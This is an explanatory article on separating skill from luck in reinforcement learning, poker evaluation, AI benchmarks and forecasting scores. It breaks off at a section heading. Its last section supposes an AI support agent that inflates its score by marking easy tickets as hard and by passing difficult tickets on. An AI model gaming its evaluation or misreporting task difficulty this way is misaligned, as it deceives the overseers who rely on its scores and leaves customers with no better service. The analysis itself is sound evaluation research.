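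Taking the gamble and losing is a good choice with a bad result, and its reward splits into baseline, skill and luck as 0 = 5.5 + 0.5 − 6. Raw reward would give the losing gamble a credit of 0 and the sure 5 a credit of 5. Subtracting the baseline of 5.5 helps, but the losing gamble then gets −5.5, so the four gambles in ten that lose still push the policy away from the better choice. With the baseline subtracted, the gamble's average credit is 0.6 × 4.5 − 0.4 × 5.5 = 0.5. This equals its skill term, but the skill term is 0.5 whether the gamble wins or loses.

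The heating controller's cold day splits in the same way. If the controller is equally likely to choose either schedule, expected use is 295 kWh. If it chooses the better schedule and uses 350 kWh because the cold added 60, then −350 = −295 + 5 − 60, where 5 is the skill term and −60 is the luck term. The split doesn't require anyone to identify the cold as the cause, since the luck term would also be −60 if a crowd of visitors or a faulty meter had added the 60 kWh. That is convenient for training, but an owner can't use the split to find out why the bill was high.

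### Fitting the terms to recorded runs

A learner does not know V and Q at the start. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021) presents a method for learning the advantages without learning Q first. The method fits a starting value and a set of advantages so that their sum matches the observed returns with the smallest squared error. In each situation the advantages must average zero under the policy, because otherwise the fit could move credit freely between the starting value and the actions. The paper describes this as learning "to distribute the return rather than to predict it".

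That method has no luck term. Pan and Schölkopf added one in 2024, with the requirement that luck must average zero after each action. If the odds of the gamble are known, a learner that has seen each result once has three equations:

V + A(sure) = 5

V + A(gamble) + B(win) = 10

V + A(gamble) + B(lose) = 0.

The policy picks each option half the time, so the two advantages must add up to zero. The gamble wins 60% of the time, so 0.6 · B(win) + 0.4 · B(lose) must also equal zero. The only split that meets both conditions is the one in the table above. A learner that only averaged the payouts would need about 96 gambles before the gamble's lead of 1 over the sure payout of 5 equalled two standard errors.

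Most of that reduction comes from knowing the odds. If the learner has to estimate them from its own gambles, its value for the gamble is the average payout, and it again needs about 96. The luck term can still help in longer tasks, because the learner can pool what it has seen of the same chance event across runs that began differently. In a small test problem with a random step near the end, Pan and Schölkopf's method estimated the starting values better than the version without a luck term, even when it had to learn the odds.

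Leaving out the luck term can also bias the estimates when a learner reuses runs collected by a different policy. In one of Pan and Schölkopf's examples, half of all runs end early with no reward. In the other half, the system chooses "up", which earns 1, or "down", which earns 0. Always choosing "up" is therefore worth 0.5. Suppose a learner estimates this value from runs collected by a policy that chose "up" and "down" equally often. Without a luck term, the fit accounts for the "down" runs by giving that choice a low advantage. The remaining runs contain one success for every two early ends, so the estimate is 1/3. With the luck term, the fit is constrained by the even odds of an early end, and the estimate is 0.5.

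In most tasks, nobody knows how likely each possible next situation is. Pan and Schölkopf therefore trained a separate network to sort what happens after an action into 16 kinds of event and to estimate the probability of each kind.

### Results on Atari games

In their 2024 tests, Pan and Schölkopf used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. They trained each agent on 10 million frames and repeated every setting 20 times. All the agents reused old runs and differed only in how they estimated values. Tree Backup, one of the comparison methods, is an established way of learning from another policy's runs. The table gives average scores when each estimate used 32 steps of recorded play.

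| Game | Neither term | Skill term only | Skill and luck terms | Tree Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix (random events) | 2.0 | 215 | 269 | 39 |
| Freeway (random events) | 8.2 | 58.8 | 62.9 | 5.1 |
| Seaquest (random events) | 4.0 | 822 | 1,225 | 266 |
| Breakout (deterministic) | 3,179 | 8,120 | 7,372 | 10,140 |
| Space Invaders (deterministic) | 308 | 12,560 | 14,970 | 17,374 |

On the three games with random events, the luck term raised the score whether the estimates used 8, 16 or 32 steps. The gain was 4% to 25% on Asterix (the smallest gain is within the margin of error), 7% to 12% on Freeway and 49% to 103% on Seaquest. The term made no consistent difference on Breakout, which has nothing random for it to capture after the start. Space Invaders is also deterministic, but the luck term raised its scores by about 20%. Pan and Schölkopf suggest this is probably because the agent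 cannot observe everything that affects the game, so the effects of hidden causes look random.

The 2026 paper extends the method to such partly observed tasks. Expected returns depend on the whole history of observations, actions and rewards, so luck includes anything that could not be known from that history. Pan and Schölkopf also replaced the network that modelled chance events. The old network, which reconstructed the next image, had raised training time from about 2 hours to about 15. Its replacement produces 16 predictions of a compressed description of that image, and training mostly adjusts the closest one.

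Pan and Schölkopf tested the new agent on 47 full Atari games, training it for 20 million frames in each of five runs per game. A fairly small version scored about as well as Rainbow, an older system, did after 200 million frames. The largest version matched a Rainbow with a deeper image network, again with a tenth of the frames. It also learned from fewer frames than DreamerV3, a system of similar size that trains on play simulated by a learned model of the game. However, they changed several of DreamerV3's settings to make the comparison closer, which may have lowered its scores.

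These comparisons involve many differences besides the luck term, so removing one component at a time from a mid-sized agent gives better evidence. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results, relative to human players.

| Version of the agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2.79 |
| Last few frames instead of the full history | 2.33 |
| No luck term | 1.75 |
| One step of recorded play at a time instead of 16 | 1.05 |

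The luck term had a large effect, but the effect varied between games. Without it, the average score on Asterix fell from about 92,000 to 13,000, while the score on Atlantis rose from about 791,000 to 941,000. According to Pan and Schölkopf, the new network for chance events adds little to the running time. However, it adds more settings to choose and has 21 million parameters, more than twice as many as the mid-sized agent's image network.

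### Baselines learned from later events

Another approach keeps the return whole and uses a better baseline. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a soccer game. Alice, who is new in town, plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. Alice could not have known this beforehand, so an ordinary baseline gives her team a 50% chance of winning, and the win reinforces her mistakes. Megan's ability is obvious by the end of the game, and Alice's actions did not affect it. A baseline that includes Megan's ability would predict a win, so Alice would get almost no credit.

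Mao and colleagues' baseline does the same with recorded conditions. In counterfactual credit assignment, the system has to learn which later events to include. One network condenses the whole run into a summary, Φ. A second predicts the return from the current situation and Φ, which trains the first to include whatever affected the return. A third predicts from Φ which action the system took. If its predictions differ from the policy's probabilities, Φ must contain information about the action, and training penalises the first network for this. The policy then learns from the return minus the second network's prediction.

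If Φ carries no information about the action, this baseline leaves the average update unchanged, for the same reason any other valid baseline does. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the variance of the resulting advantage estimate is no higher than that of an estimate made with an ordinary baseline.

In one of their tests, an agent can pick up a key in the first room and collect ten apples in the second. In the third, it earns 1 if it has the key to open a door. The apples are worth 1 each in some runs and 10 each in others, so an agent that always collects them all gets 10 or 100 from them, and its ordinary baseline is 55. With this baseline, taking the key and opening the door gets a credit of 46 in a lucky run and −44 in an unlucky one, compared with 45 and −45 for leaving the key. If the baseline includes the value of the apples, the credit is 1 for taking the key and 0 for leaving it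 in every run. With the ordinary baseline, luck has a standard deviation of 45. By the rule used for the heating schedules, detecting the difference of 1 would then take 16,200 runs with the key and as many without it.

An ordinary learner needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. Counterfactual credit assignment solved the task quickly and consistently, and did better than two versions of the method from *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), which estimates how relevant an action was to a past outcome. When every apple was worth 1, the ordinary learner solved the task too, and the learned baseline gave no advantage.

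A harder test combined up to six tasks in each run, with rewards ranging from 2 to 100. The new method solved all of them in fewer than 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, the ordinary learner could reliably solve only the two tasks with the largest rewards, because luck in those two obscured the results of the others.

The method's weakness appeared in a simpler problem, in which the agent had to match a number and received a noisy reward. The ordinary learner did much worse as the noise increased, while the new one was largely unaffected. But the new method did worse when there was almost no noise. Its summary, Φ, still contained a little information about the action, so the baseline included part of the reward the agent had earned. If Φ revealed the action completely, the baseline would predict the whole return and the agent would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this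 to learned helplessness.

Counterfactual credit assignment and Pan and Schölkopf's skill term can score the same choice differently. Suppose the result of the gamble is announced even when the policy takes the sure 5. The announcement does not depend on the choice, so counterfactual credit assignment can include it in the baseline. After a losing draw, the policy's expected reward is 2.5, the average of 5 and 0, so the gamble scores −2.5. Pan and Schölkopf's skill term is +0.5 because it averages over the draws that might have occurred, while counterfactual credit assignment compares the two choices under the draw that did occur, when the sure 5 was better. Averaged over all draws, the gamble scores +0.5 by either method, and including the draw in the baseline halves the variance of the update compared with a fixed baseline of 5.5.

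*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that counterfactual credit assignment counts the system's later actions as part of the luck when evaluating the current one. Pan and Schölkopf's split instead gives each later action its own skill term.

### Skill relative to a policy

The skill term is an advantage, so it is measured relative to the current policy and changes as the policy improves. Once the policy always gambles, its expected return is 6, and a losing gamble splits into 0 = 6 + 0 − 6, where the middle term is skill. Skill has fallen to zero even though gambling is as good a choice as before. A policy that always takes the best action has no skill by this measure, so an owner can't compare two finished systems by adding up each one's skill terms. To compare them, the owner can measure both against the same reference policy. Against the policy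 that picks evenly, always gambling averages +0.5 and always taking the sure 5 averages −0.5, which matches the difference of 1 in their expected returns.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example where this matters during training. An agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the "skill" branch, the right final action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. On the "luck" branch, a coin toss sets the reward to 1 or 0 whatever the agent does. Both branches are worth 0.5 to an agent that acts at random, so choosing the skill branch has an advantage of zero. The advantage rises to 0.25 once the agent has learned the right final action but still picks its branch at random.

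Li and colleagues think the first action should get more credit in a successful run on the skill branch, but none of the earlier methods they compared gave it more. Their method re-simulates each run with some of its actions replaced by those of a reference policy, then divides the difference in return among the actions. When noise was added to every reward, it learned this task more reliably than the earlier methods, though several of them matched or beat it without noise. Re-simulation doubled the number of steps per run, but the method needed at most a quarter as many runs. In another task, with 16 re-simulations per run, it needed fewer runs but more simulation in total. Both tasks were small and artificial.

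The choice of reference policy can greatly change how much credit each step receives. Li and colleagues applied their method to a 13-step run in which an agent fetched a key, unlocked a door and walked to a goal. Nearly every step received similar credit when the reference policy acted randomly, but the steps after the door received almost none when the reference policy could already walk to the goal.

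### Errors in the expected return

A wrong estimate of the expected return can make luck look like skill. There is about a 17% chance that four or fewer of ten gambles win. If that happens, a learner that relies on the average payout will value the gamble at 4 or less and record each gamble as a bad choice. The terms add up to the return for any set of estimates, so a correct total is not evidence that the split is right.

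Skill can also be mistaken for luck. If the heating controller's value estimates leave out the temperature of its water tank, warming the tank before a cold day looks like a waste of energy, and the next day's saving looks like good luck.

A developer can catch some of these errors by checking the luck terms on fresh runs, where they should average zero after each action. If the gamble's estimated value is 4, its luck will average +2. But the check covers only the behaviour in the records. In one of Pan and Schölkopf's examples from 2026, a system earns 1 if its second action repeats its first, and the recorded policy always did this. If the training data leave out the first action, both second actions appear to earn 1 every time, so repeating the first gets no credit. The luck terms are still all zero, so the check misses the error. In their Atari tests, the average score changed by about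 10% when the policy that collected the data could use history that was missing in training.

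## How can evaluation scores be corrected for luck and difficulty?

An Atari agent that splits its score into skill and luck has to estimate the probability of each chance event. This is easier in a card game, where the probabilities can be calculated from the known contents of the deck. Poker researchers use these probabilities to remove much of the luck from the results of finished matches.

Poker scores need correcting for luck because the results are extremely noisy. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. The program lost more than 9 big blinds (a big blind is a forced bet at the start of each hand) per 100 hands, a margin that professionals consider huge. Even so, *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

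### Removing the luck of the cards

AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, needs an estimate u of how many chips each situation is worth to a player. After every random event whose probabilities the evaluator knows, it adds a correction to the player's result:

correction = E[u] − u(o).

Here u(o) is the estimated value after the outcome o that occurred, and E[u] is the average over all the outcomes that could have occurred. The correction is negative after good luck and positive after bad luck. Its own average is

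Σₒ P(o) · (E[u] − u(o)) = E[u] − E[u] = 0,

so it doesn't bias the player's average result, however poor the estimates are.

The evaluator knows the probabilities of the cards and of the choices made by any player whose strategy is on file. Good poker programs make many choices partly at random to avoid becoming predictable, and AIVAT corrects for luck in those choices as it does for luck in the cards.

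Burch and colleagues illustrate the method with a hand of Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker used in research, played with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player puts in 1 chip and gets a private card, and a shared card appears after the first round of betting. The program under test has a queen and its opponent has a king. Neither bets in the first round. The shared card is a jack, the opponent bets 4 chips, and the program matches the bet and loses 5 chips in all.

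The estimates below are invented. Suppose the game is even before the deal, and holding a queen against a king is worth −1 to the program. The shared card could be the other queen, worth +3, the other king, worth −3, or one of the two jacks, worth −2 each. The average over these four cards is −1. Facing the bet, the program folds half the time and loses 1 chip, and calls half the time and loses 5, for an average of −3.

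| Random event | Average over possible outcomes | Value of actual outcome | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cards: queen against king | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Shared card: jack | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Program's choice: call | −3 | −5 | +2 |

The adjusted result is −5 + 1 + 1 + 2 = −1. If the program had folded, it would have lost 1 chip and the last correction would have been −2, so the adjusted result would still be −1. The remaining loss of 1 chip comes from the opponent's bet, which lowered the program's expected result from −2 to −3. AIVAT cannot correct for that bet because the evaluator does not know how often this opponent makes it.

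Pan and Schölkopf compare each action with what the policy usually does, so they would count the program's call as a lack of skill. AIVAT counts it as bad luck because it evaluates the whole policy, which calls half the time in this situation.

The full method also averages over the private cards the program could have held. The opponent cannot see those cards and so would have acted the same way, and the program's known strategy gives the probability that it would have taken the same actions with each possible hand.

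In a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of the result from 26.0 to 8.1 chips a hand, so an evaluator needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. MIVAT, an earlier method that corrects only for the cards, reduced the standard deviation by 18%, so it needs about a third fewer hands. AIVAT's reduction depends on the quality of its estimates. In Leduc hold'em, it reduced the standard deviation by 99.8% when both players used the strategy behind the estimates, and by 48% to 75% against an opponent that called or raised at random.

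### What the correction changes in practice

Sometimes the correction hardly changes the score but makes it much more certain. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a poker program that played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. It won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands, just over 4 standard errors above zero. After correcting for luck with AIVAT, its win rate was 48.6, more than 20 standard errors above zero.

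In other cases, correcting for luck reverses the result. The program Pluribus played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals and lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. Its developers used AIVAT to correct for luck and estimated a gain of 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. The gain is 1.9 standard errors above zero, which is good but not overwhelming evidence. Most of the improvement in precision came from knowing the probabilities with which Pluribus chose its actions. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, did not have those probabilities, so they could correct only for the cards. One standard version of that correction left the standard error at 8.5, and another, with estimates learned from less data, raised it to 9.9.

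Researchers now use the method on language models. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) tested each model over 5,000 hands against a strong poker program made by their own company. The figures are in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Player | Raw result | After AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (extra-high reasoning) | −26.3 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high reasoning) | +29.1 | −17.8 |
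| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 |
| A program that always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 |

On raw winnings, GPT-5.4 beat a far stronger opponent and finished 55 ahead of GPT-5.3. After the correction, the two are less than 2 apart, too close to rank. GPT-5.4's result fell from 29.1 to 5.5 when Provost and colleagues averaged over the hands their program could have held. Luck in the cards accounted for another 9.6, and luck in the opponent's choices for 13.8. Such swings are normal over so few hands. Burch and colleagues' figures, from a game with smaller stakes, imply a standard error of about 18 for raw winnings over 5,000 hands.

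Removing luck from a score does not broaden what the test measures. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but would lose every game to one who noticed the pattern. Like the random player, Provost and colleagues' program does not adapt to its opponents, so even a score with all luck removed would not show how badly a predictable model could lose to an opponent that does.

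An evaluator also has to choose the value estimates before looking at the results, because the correction is guaranteed to be unbiased only if they are chosen in advance. Kim and Sandholm gave every situation in the Pluribus data its own value and tuned those values to the data. They could then "prove", with overwhelming statistical significance, that each of the 14 players had won, and they could use different values to "prove" that each had lost.

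### Repeated runs of coding agents

A coding agent's random choices of words can change its score from run to run, even when no server crashes and every test is fair. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the size of this effect in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two randomness settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs.

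The best and worst of an agent's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent based on Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation was typically 1.5 points, so the difference between two scores of the same agent has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Many developers announce improvements of 2 or 3 points after scoring each agent only once.

Setting the randomness to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next token, did not help. Small differences in how the computer rounds and groups its calculations can still change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and that token influences everything the agent does afterwards. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens and then phrased its next step slightly differently. In one run it searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong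 place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

The usual way to reduce the effect of luck is to average several runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

Running an agent repeatedly on the same tasks averages out the luck in its choices, but not the luck in which tasks were chosen. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on one set of 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If each run had used 500 new tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would have been about 2.1 points. About half of that variance comes from the choice of tasks, so rerunning the agent on the same 500 would not reduce it.

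Some researchers look for luck within single runs instead. *AgentLens* (2026) classes 10.7% of passing coding runs as "lucky" because the agent retried blindly, skipped checks or worked in a muddled order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. These labels describe how the agent worked, not how often it would succeed. A model that passes ten runs out of ten by retrying blindly may be wasteful, but its score does not depend on luck.

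Repeated runs also show how much tasks differ in difficulty. DeepSWE-preview solved 15.5% of tasks on all five attempts and failed 47.1% on all five. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving every task, those figures would be about 0.5% and 12%. Its average score therefore depends heavily on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard tasks, which matters when comparing systems that took different tests.

### Forecasting questions

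ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks language models and people for the probability of future events. Its questions change every two weeks, so a model released this year can't answer the same questions that an older one did. The basic measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

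Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe an adjustment that subtracts each question's difficulty. Suppose forecaster A scores 0.10 on questions where the typical score is 0.08, and forecaster B scores 0.20 on questions where it is 0.25. Their adjusted scores are

A: 0.10 − 0.08 = +0.02

B: 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05.

B is better after adjustment, although A's raw score is half as large.

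The benchmark estimates difficulty in two ways. Half of its questions come from prediction markets, where the market price is itself a forecast, and the price's Brier score serves as the difficulty. For the other half, which a program generates from databases, a *two-way fixed effects* model treats every score as the sum of one number for the forecaster, one for the question and an error:

score = aᵢ + dⱼ + error.

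Fitting all the scores together gives each question's difficulty dⱼ, provided that enough forecasters have answered questions in common.

That condition is a problem for the comparison that has attracted the most attention, between AI models and superforecasters. A group of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, answered one set of questions in July 2024. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of them. Bastani and colleagues give the superforecasters a score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 a score of 0.101, but acknowledge that the comparison relies entirely on extrapolation through models that came in between. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, makes the same objection in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI models, still measured against the superforecasters' 2024 answers, had probably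 reached parity with them. It also announced a new round with human forecasters for the autumn.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a detailed analysis on a web forum, recalculated the scores on market questions. The superforecasters' raw score was 0.0830 and the market's 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Both numbers are final, because their forecasts and the outcomes cannot change. Yet their published score on these questions, where higher is better, fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. ForecastBench converts adjusted scores to a 0–100 scale by the formula

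index = 100 · (1 − √(adjusted score + C)),

where C is the average difficulty of all the market questions so far. As harder questions entered the pool, C rose by 37% and everyone's index fell. Rankings on a given day are unaffected, but a reader who compared April's figure with August's would conclude that the superforecasters had got worse.

Subtraction also favours forecasters who happen to get harder questions, because it assumes that forecasters have the same edge over the market on easy and hard questions, and Dominus found that they do not. When the market's score is worse by 0.10, the average forecaster's score is worse by only about 0.067. Someone whose questions are harder by that amount therefore gains about 0.033 after adjustment, almost twice the superforecasters' whole lead over the market. The superforecasters' own questions included a balanced mix of easy and hard ones, so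 the effect on their scores was only about 0.0006, but it took a check to establish this.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Subtracting an average works badly for pass rates near 0% or 100%, because a system that already passes 98% of easy tasks has little room to show that it is better. School examiners solved this decades ago with *item response models*. A common version gives the probability that system i solves task j as

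P(i solves j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ · (θᵢ − bⱼ))),

where θᵢ is the system's ability, bⱼ the task's difficulty and aⱼ its *discrimination*, which is how sharply the task separates stronger systems from weaker ones. A system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The analyst searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit all the recorded results at once.

Suppose model A scores 80% on benchmark 1 and model B scores 50% on benchmark 2, and neither has taken the other's test. An older model C has taken both, and scored 50% on the first and 20% on the second. Let every discrimination be 1, treat each benchmark as a single task, and set C's ability to 0. Benchmark 1 then has a difficulty of 0 and benchmark 2 a difficulty of 1.39. A and B both have an ability of 1.39, so they are equally able despite the 30-point gap in their raw scores.

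These estimates all depend on C, the only shared model. If C's true pass rate on benchmark 2 is 30% and it scored 20% through bad luck, the benchmark's difficulty is only 0.85. B's ability is then also 0.85, and its expected score on benchmark 1 is 70%, not 80%. Such errors would largely cancel out across many shared models, but with only one they carry over fully into the comparison.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, applies this approach to AI benchmarks. It currently combines 41 benchmarks and estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. Models that overlap in time link the old benchmarks to the new ones, so the index can compare models released years apart, even if the later models get full marks on every benchmark the earlier ones took.

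The probabilities depend only on the differences between ability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and may revise those anchors as it adds models and benchmarks. A 10-point rise does not correspond to a fixed increase in the number of tasks solved.

The index also assumes that one number can describe a model. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* objects to placing people on the same scale as models, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single difficulty is right for both. It fits four separate abilities instead of one.

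### Difficulty measured in human time

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, takes difficulty from people instead of from other models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes how its researchers timed human experts on software and research tasks. They then defined a model's *50% time horizon* as the human time of the tasks that the model completes half the time. The curve they fit can be written as

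P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

where t is the human time for a task, h the horizon and k the steepness. If k is 1 and the horizon is 2 hours, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. This is an item response model in which a stopwatch has already fixed the difficulties.

Hours are easier to interpret than index points, and new models entering the pool don't change them. But the test needs tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take people 8 hours or longer. If all 31 took exactly 8 hours and k were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 21 of them and one with a 32-hour horizon about 25, so doubling the horizon would add only about four completed tasks. METR states on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements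 above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A reading in that range is better treated as a sign that the tasks are too short to measure the model than as a number to compare.

The human times contain errors too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for these errors might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the effect could plausibly range from no change to a 60% reduction.

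A larger problem is that the time a task takes people doesn't always predict how hard it is for AI. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), horizons on mathematics are similar to those on software, but horizons on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. OpenAI found no correlation, in a set of freelance programming jobs, between a job's price, which should roughly track the hours of work, and a model's chance of success. A manager therefore can't use a horizon measured on one kind of work to predict how an AI system will do on another.

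### When to report the raw score as well

If every system has taken the same tasks, adjusting scores for difficulty is often unnecessary, because subtracting the same average difficulty from each score doesn't change the ranking or the gaps between systems. Raw scores are also easier to check and don't require a model of task difficulty.

When systems are tested on different tasks, adjusted scores are better for comparing them but can make a poor system look good. Forecaster B had the better adjusted score, but its raw score of 0.20 is not much better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% to every question. A coding agent that solves 6% of tasks when others average 2% is far better than its competitors, but it still fails 94% of the time. A company that wants to rely on either system needs its raw score, ideally on tasks like the company's own, because failures will affect customers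 even when the tasks are hard.

The raw score also provides a check on the correction. AIVAT's corrections average zero, so over enough hands the raw and adjusted results must agree to within the noise, as DeepStack's 49.2 and 48.6 did. Kim and Sandholm's tuned values fail this check. One set gave Pluribus a win of 206 big blinds per 100 hands, when its raw result was a loss of 7 with a standard error of 8.8. Luck could not plausibly explain a gap of 24 standard errors, so a reader who saw both numbers would know that something was wrong with the correction.

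## What goes wrong when the system can influence the adjustment or the standard?

An evaluator who tunes a correction after seeing the results can make any poker player look like a winner. A system can benefit similarly if its actions affect the correction.

Suppose a company has an AI agent that answers support tickets, and agents of its type resolve 80% of easy tickets and 40% of hard ones. The company gives each ticket 1 if the agent resolves it and 0 if not, then subtracts the expected rate for that difficulty. An average agent then scores zero on average, whatever mix of tickets it gets. But if the agent fills in the difficulty field itself, it can mark an easy ticket as hard. It still resolves the ticket 80% of the time, but the company subtracts 0.4 instead of 0.8, so its expected score rises from 0 to 0.4 even though the customer gets the same service.

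If half the tickets are easy, marking all tickets as hard adds 0.2 to the average score. To gain that much without mislabelling, the agent would have to resolve 80% of all tickets instead of 60%. Training is likely to teach the agent to mislabel tickets first, because changing one field is easier than learning to solve more problems.

The company might try to fix this by recalculating the expected rates from recent tickets. If nearly every agent marks every ticket as hard, the expected rate for "hard" tickets rises to 60% and those agents' average score returns to zero. But an agent that still labels honestly now averages −0.1, because it scores zero on easy tickets and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on hard ones.

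### Diagnoses that raise payments

American health insurance has the same problem on a large scale. Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65, lets its members get their benefits from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, adjusted by a risk score. The score is higher for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs, and the insurers submit those diagnoses themselves.

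MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that these risk scores were about 14% higher in 2024 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. Some insurers submit fraudulent diagnoses, but others record real ones more thoroughly than doctors in traditional Medicare do. MedPAC often cannot separate the causes. Either way, the payments are too high, because the same person gets a higher score with a private insurer.

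The government has two defences. It has phased in a new risk model, which MedPAC estimates reduced the gap by 2.9 percentage points in each year from 2024 to 2026. It also cuts every private insurer's risk scores by 5.9%, the legal minimum. MedPAC projects that scores in 2026 will be about 10% too high before the cut and 4% too high after it, at a cost of $22 billion.

A flat cut takes too much from some insurers and too little from others. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans that lost more from the cut than they had gained from extra coding. Eight organisations had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare's and kept most of the gain. The insurers that code least are in much the same position as the honest support agent.

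The size of the problem is disputed. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis that puts the coding difference at only 1.5% to 2%. The group campaigns for Medicare Advantage, but the figure is hard to dismiss because it comes from leaders of the government agency that runs Medicare. Even by that estimate, private insurers' scores are higher than traditional Medicare's.

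MedPAC attributes a larger sum, $57 billion, to *favourable selection*, in which people who will cost less than their risk scores predict are more likely to join private plans. This can happen without anyone reporting a false diagnosis, because people with the same score can differ a good deal in cost. Some of it comes from members' own preferences, but insurers can also design benefits that appeal less to expensive members.

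### Turning away difficult cases

Surgeons can select their patients more directly. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery. It added surgeons' rates in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. These "report cards" adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that hospitals would not look bad for taking difficult cases. But a surgeon who examines a patient learns things that the database doesn't record. Two patients may both be recorded as having diabetes, for example, and only the surgeon may know that one has a much more severe form.

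*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly Medicare patients in the two states with those elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. It measured illness by how much hospital care each patient had received in the previous year. After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7% to 5.3% less ill than expected from the trend elsewhere. Heart-attack patients showed no such decline. In an earlier survey it cites, 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards.

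The share of bypass patients who died within a year of surgery fell by about 1 percentage point, but surgeons were operating on healthier people. Among heart-attack patients who had already been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Deaths in this group rose significantly in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. More of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which was a benefit, but Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good in their first few years. The long-run effects could be better if hospitals improve or weak surgeons leave.

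Surgeons have reasons besides hidden information to avoid sick patients. Weak and strong surgeons are hardest to tell apart on healthy patients, because both do well. Results for sick patients are also less predictable, so a surgeon who fears one disastrous year will prefer healthy ones. This second reason doesn't apply to an AI system trained to maximise its average score, but it might apply to the developer deciding which benchmarks to report.

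A support agent can select its cases even when someone else labels them correctly. Suppose half of the hard tickets are password problems on old phones, which it resolves 60% of the time, and half are billing disputes, which it resolves 20% of the time. Both are labelled hard, with an expected resolution rate of 40%. If the agent passes the billing disputes to a human and the company scores only the tickets it keeps, its average score on hard tickets rises from 0 to 0.2. Scoring only those tickets is the same mistake as leaving out runs that the agent caused to crash.

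The company could fix this by counting every ticket passed on as unresolved, for a score of −0.4. The agent would then score higher by keeping the billing disputes, which average −0.2, even when a colleague would have handled them well. Crediting the agent with the colleague's result avoids that, but an agent that passes on every ticket would then get the colleague's score, so the company also has to deduct points for the colleague's time.

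### Standards based on other systems or past results

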